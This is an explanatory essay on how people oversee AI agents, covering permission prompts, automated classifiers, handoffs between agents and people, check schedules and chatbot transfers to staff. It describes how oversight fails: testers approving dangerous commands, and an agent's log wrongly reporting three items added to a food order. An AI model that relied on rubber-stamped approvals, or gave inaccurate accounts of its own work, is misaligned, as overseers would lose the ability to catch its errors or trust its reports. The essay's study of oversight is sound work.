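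| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic reads this as a change of method, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that the data can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

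OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that over half of OpenAI researchers' successful 4 to 8 hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. The figure shows that long tasks still depend on people, but it doesn't distinguish interventions that rescued the work from those that only expressed a preference, as about half of the Porsche commuters' interventions did.

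### Approving without reading

Many agents also ask for permission before single actions, such as running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these prompts. Of those surveyed, 47.7 per cent believed they read the prompts carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third had grown less careful over time. Even so, 76.6 per cent looked harder at risky requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

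People's reports of their own care deserve some doubt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts. At one point the experimenters replaced a prompt with an obviously dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

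Anthropic sells the product and was defending its decision to make the classifier the default. The testers also knew they were in a study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than people at work. The decline with repetition is harder to dismiss and fits the cry-wolf effect, because nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless.

These catch rates change the escalation rule drastically. At 13.6 per cent, the 4-minute question about a 60-minute error is worth asking only if the chance of error is above 49 per cent. At 5 per cent it is never worth asking, because even if an error were certain, the question would save only 3 minutes on average. A person who clicks through a prompt without reading it spends only seconds, but the prompt then catches no errors.

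It may work better for an agent to ask people less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Users know whether a plan matches what they want, but a prompt may show a command whose effects they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain anything. Of its 290 incident reports, 80 involved users who had switched approvals off, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

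*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared setting rules in advance with approving each action and with automated review. As Salerno and colleagues summarise the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and the rules they wrote blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of the rules were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

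Narrower permissions look more promising. In the pre-screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of prompts. The researchers therefore limited the button to actions within a stated boundary, such as one folder, so that a careless click would do less damage. People granted these bounded permissions 3.5 times as often as under the ordinary design.

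Automated review changes when the user gets control back. In Claude Code, the classifier's refusals usually lead the agent to look for a safer route, but after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approvals. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its automated-review mode interrupt the user at least once. These users have to decide just when the work has become unusual, and they have seen little of it. They may pay more attention to a rare prompt than to their fiftieth, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users may have little or no control over automated reviewers, which are often the only alternative to constant prompts.

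### Picking up work that somebody else began

In research on interruptions, the resumption lag is the delay between returning to a task and doing something useful in it. People returning to their own work can shorten it with a cue, such as an open file or a half-written sentence, because the cue reminds them of their earlier goal. A person taking over an agent's work has no earlier goal to recall, so the same cue gives them very little information, and they have to infer why the agent did each thing.

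KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this cost in *Handoff Debt*, with agents on both sides of the handoff. They stopped an agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had a second agent continue from the same files, varying the information it had about the earlier work. The table shows the results when the same model, Qwen, did both parts.

| What the second agent received | Median steps needed | Tasks solved | Length of the opening text |
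|---|---|---|---|
| The files only | 99 | 46.4% | 7,200 characters |
| The files and the full history | 41 | 52.5% | 87,000 characters |
| The files and a free summary | 53 | 51.4% | 9,800 characters |
| The files and notes under fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% | 10,000 characters |

Information about the earlier work roughly halved the effort for the models that took over, but it improved their results much less. For two of the three models, the improvement from notes could easily be due to chance. The files alone were least adequate when the first agent had failed a test and begun to fix the problem, because they don't show what had gone wrong. An agent that escalates only after failing therefore hands over the task when a good summary matters most.

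For a person the ranking would probably be different. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, the full history would take nearly an hour to read, about as long as repairing the error in the earlier example. The opening text with notes under fixed headings would take about 7 minutes, including roughly 5 for material that all the second agents received. The notes listed the changed files, the latest test, remaining doubts, the risk of undoing something and how to check the result. No people took part in this experiment, so these reading times are calculated, not measured.

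Software filled in some of those headings directly from the logs, which matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 12 technology workers familiar with agents ran three tasks at once. One participant believed an agent's log that recorded three items added to a food order, when the shopping basket held two. Participants and agent together got the answer wrong in one of nine attempts at the food order, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at comparing the price of aquarium passes. Participants said the long records made it hard to return to a task they had left.

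The researchers then designed a display that set out the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. In a final test with another 12 people, participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people with the ordinary display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the test was small, but they suggest that a clear summary can reduce the time a person needs to respond to an agent's request without making the response more accurate.

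Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. A summary should therefore start with what the person can check, such as the date on the booking itself, and describe the method briefly.

### Planning together and checking on the way

Magentic-UI is designed to reduce the effort of involving a person by spreading that involvement over the task. Before starting, the agent shows its plan as an editable list of steps. The user can then pause the agent, take control of its browser and hand it back. The interface asks what the user changed, because the agent, like a person taking over, needs an account of what happened while it was not in control. The user must also approve actions that can't be undone.

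Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when those pauses should come. They first watched eight people check the work of existing agents. The participants looked at the final result, searched the record from the beginning if something seemed wrong, told the agent how to correct the first mistake, and waited while it redid everything after that. In 5 of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an error.

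To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a task has 30 steps of half a minute each. Each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and a check takes 1 minute and catches any error. When a check finds an error, the agent repeats everything since the previous check.

| The person checks | Expected time for the whole task |
|---|---|
| after every step | 47 minutes |
| every 5 steps | 27 minutes |
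| every 10 steps | 30 minutes |
| only at the end | 75 minutes |

Checking only at the end does badly because all 30 steps are right only 21 per cent of the time. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time, the best interval between checks would be longer, so a more reliable agent should stop less often.

Zhou and colleagues use a fuller version, in which the person finds the first wrong step and the agent redoes only what follows. They tested it with 48 people on shopping, picture editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the time to finish a task by a modest 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. However, the researchers had fixed the agent's accuracy and chosen tasks with clear right and wrong answers. A user who is still deciding what he wants can't permanently mark step 10 as correct, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues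 found that people's idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked.

### Passing a conversation to a person

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic counted, and customer service for no more than a few per cent. Programmers can read the files and undo a change, but a customer disputing a bill with a chatbot can do neither. A transfer in customer service also brings in a member of staff who joins partway through.

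The escalation rule still applies, but most of the time lost in a transfer goes on waiting and repetition. Suppose a chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of getting a bill wrong, and a mistake would lose the customer 30 minutes. A transfer means 8 minutes in a queue and 4 minutes telling the story again. The chatbot should transfer the customer only if its chance of error is above 12/30, or 40 per cent, so it should keep trying. If the member of staff receives a usable account of the conversation, the customer doesn't have to repeat the story, the threshold falls to 8/30, or 27 per cent, and the chatbot should make the transfer. The company may calculate differently, because it pays for its employee's time and not the customer's. If it counts only its own costs, it will transfer people too rarely. A direct request for a person should therefore be enough to start a transfer, whatever the chatbot's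 estimated chance of error.

The chatbot should give the employee a short summary of what the customer wants, what it has tried, and anything it has promised, since a promise the employee doesn't know about can cause a dispute. Asking the customer to confirm the summary is quicker than starting again and exposes any errors in it. Until the employee answers, the chatbot should stay in the conversation and show the expected wait, so that there is no gap in control.

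In a mental-health crisis an error can be fatal, so a chatbot should offer human help on much weaker evidence. But somebody who mentions feeling low and immediately gets a hotline number may take it as a refusal to listen and say nothing more. Asking directly about safety before pushing for a transfer avoids some of this, but a person who only hints at danger may never prompt the question.

A general-purpose chatbot can often only show a telephone number to someone in crisis, who then has to call, wait and explain everything again. A service with its own counsellors can bring one into the same conversation, which health workers call a warm handover. Some people confide in a chatbot because no human is reading, so it should ask before passing on what they have written, unless they are in immediate danger. To find out whether its transfers work in a crisis, a company should count how many people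 reached a counsellor rather than how many saw the number.
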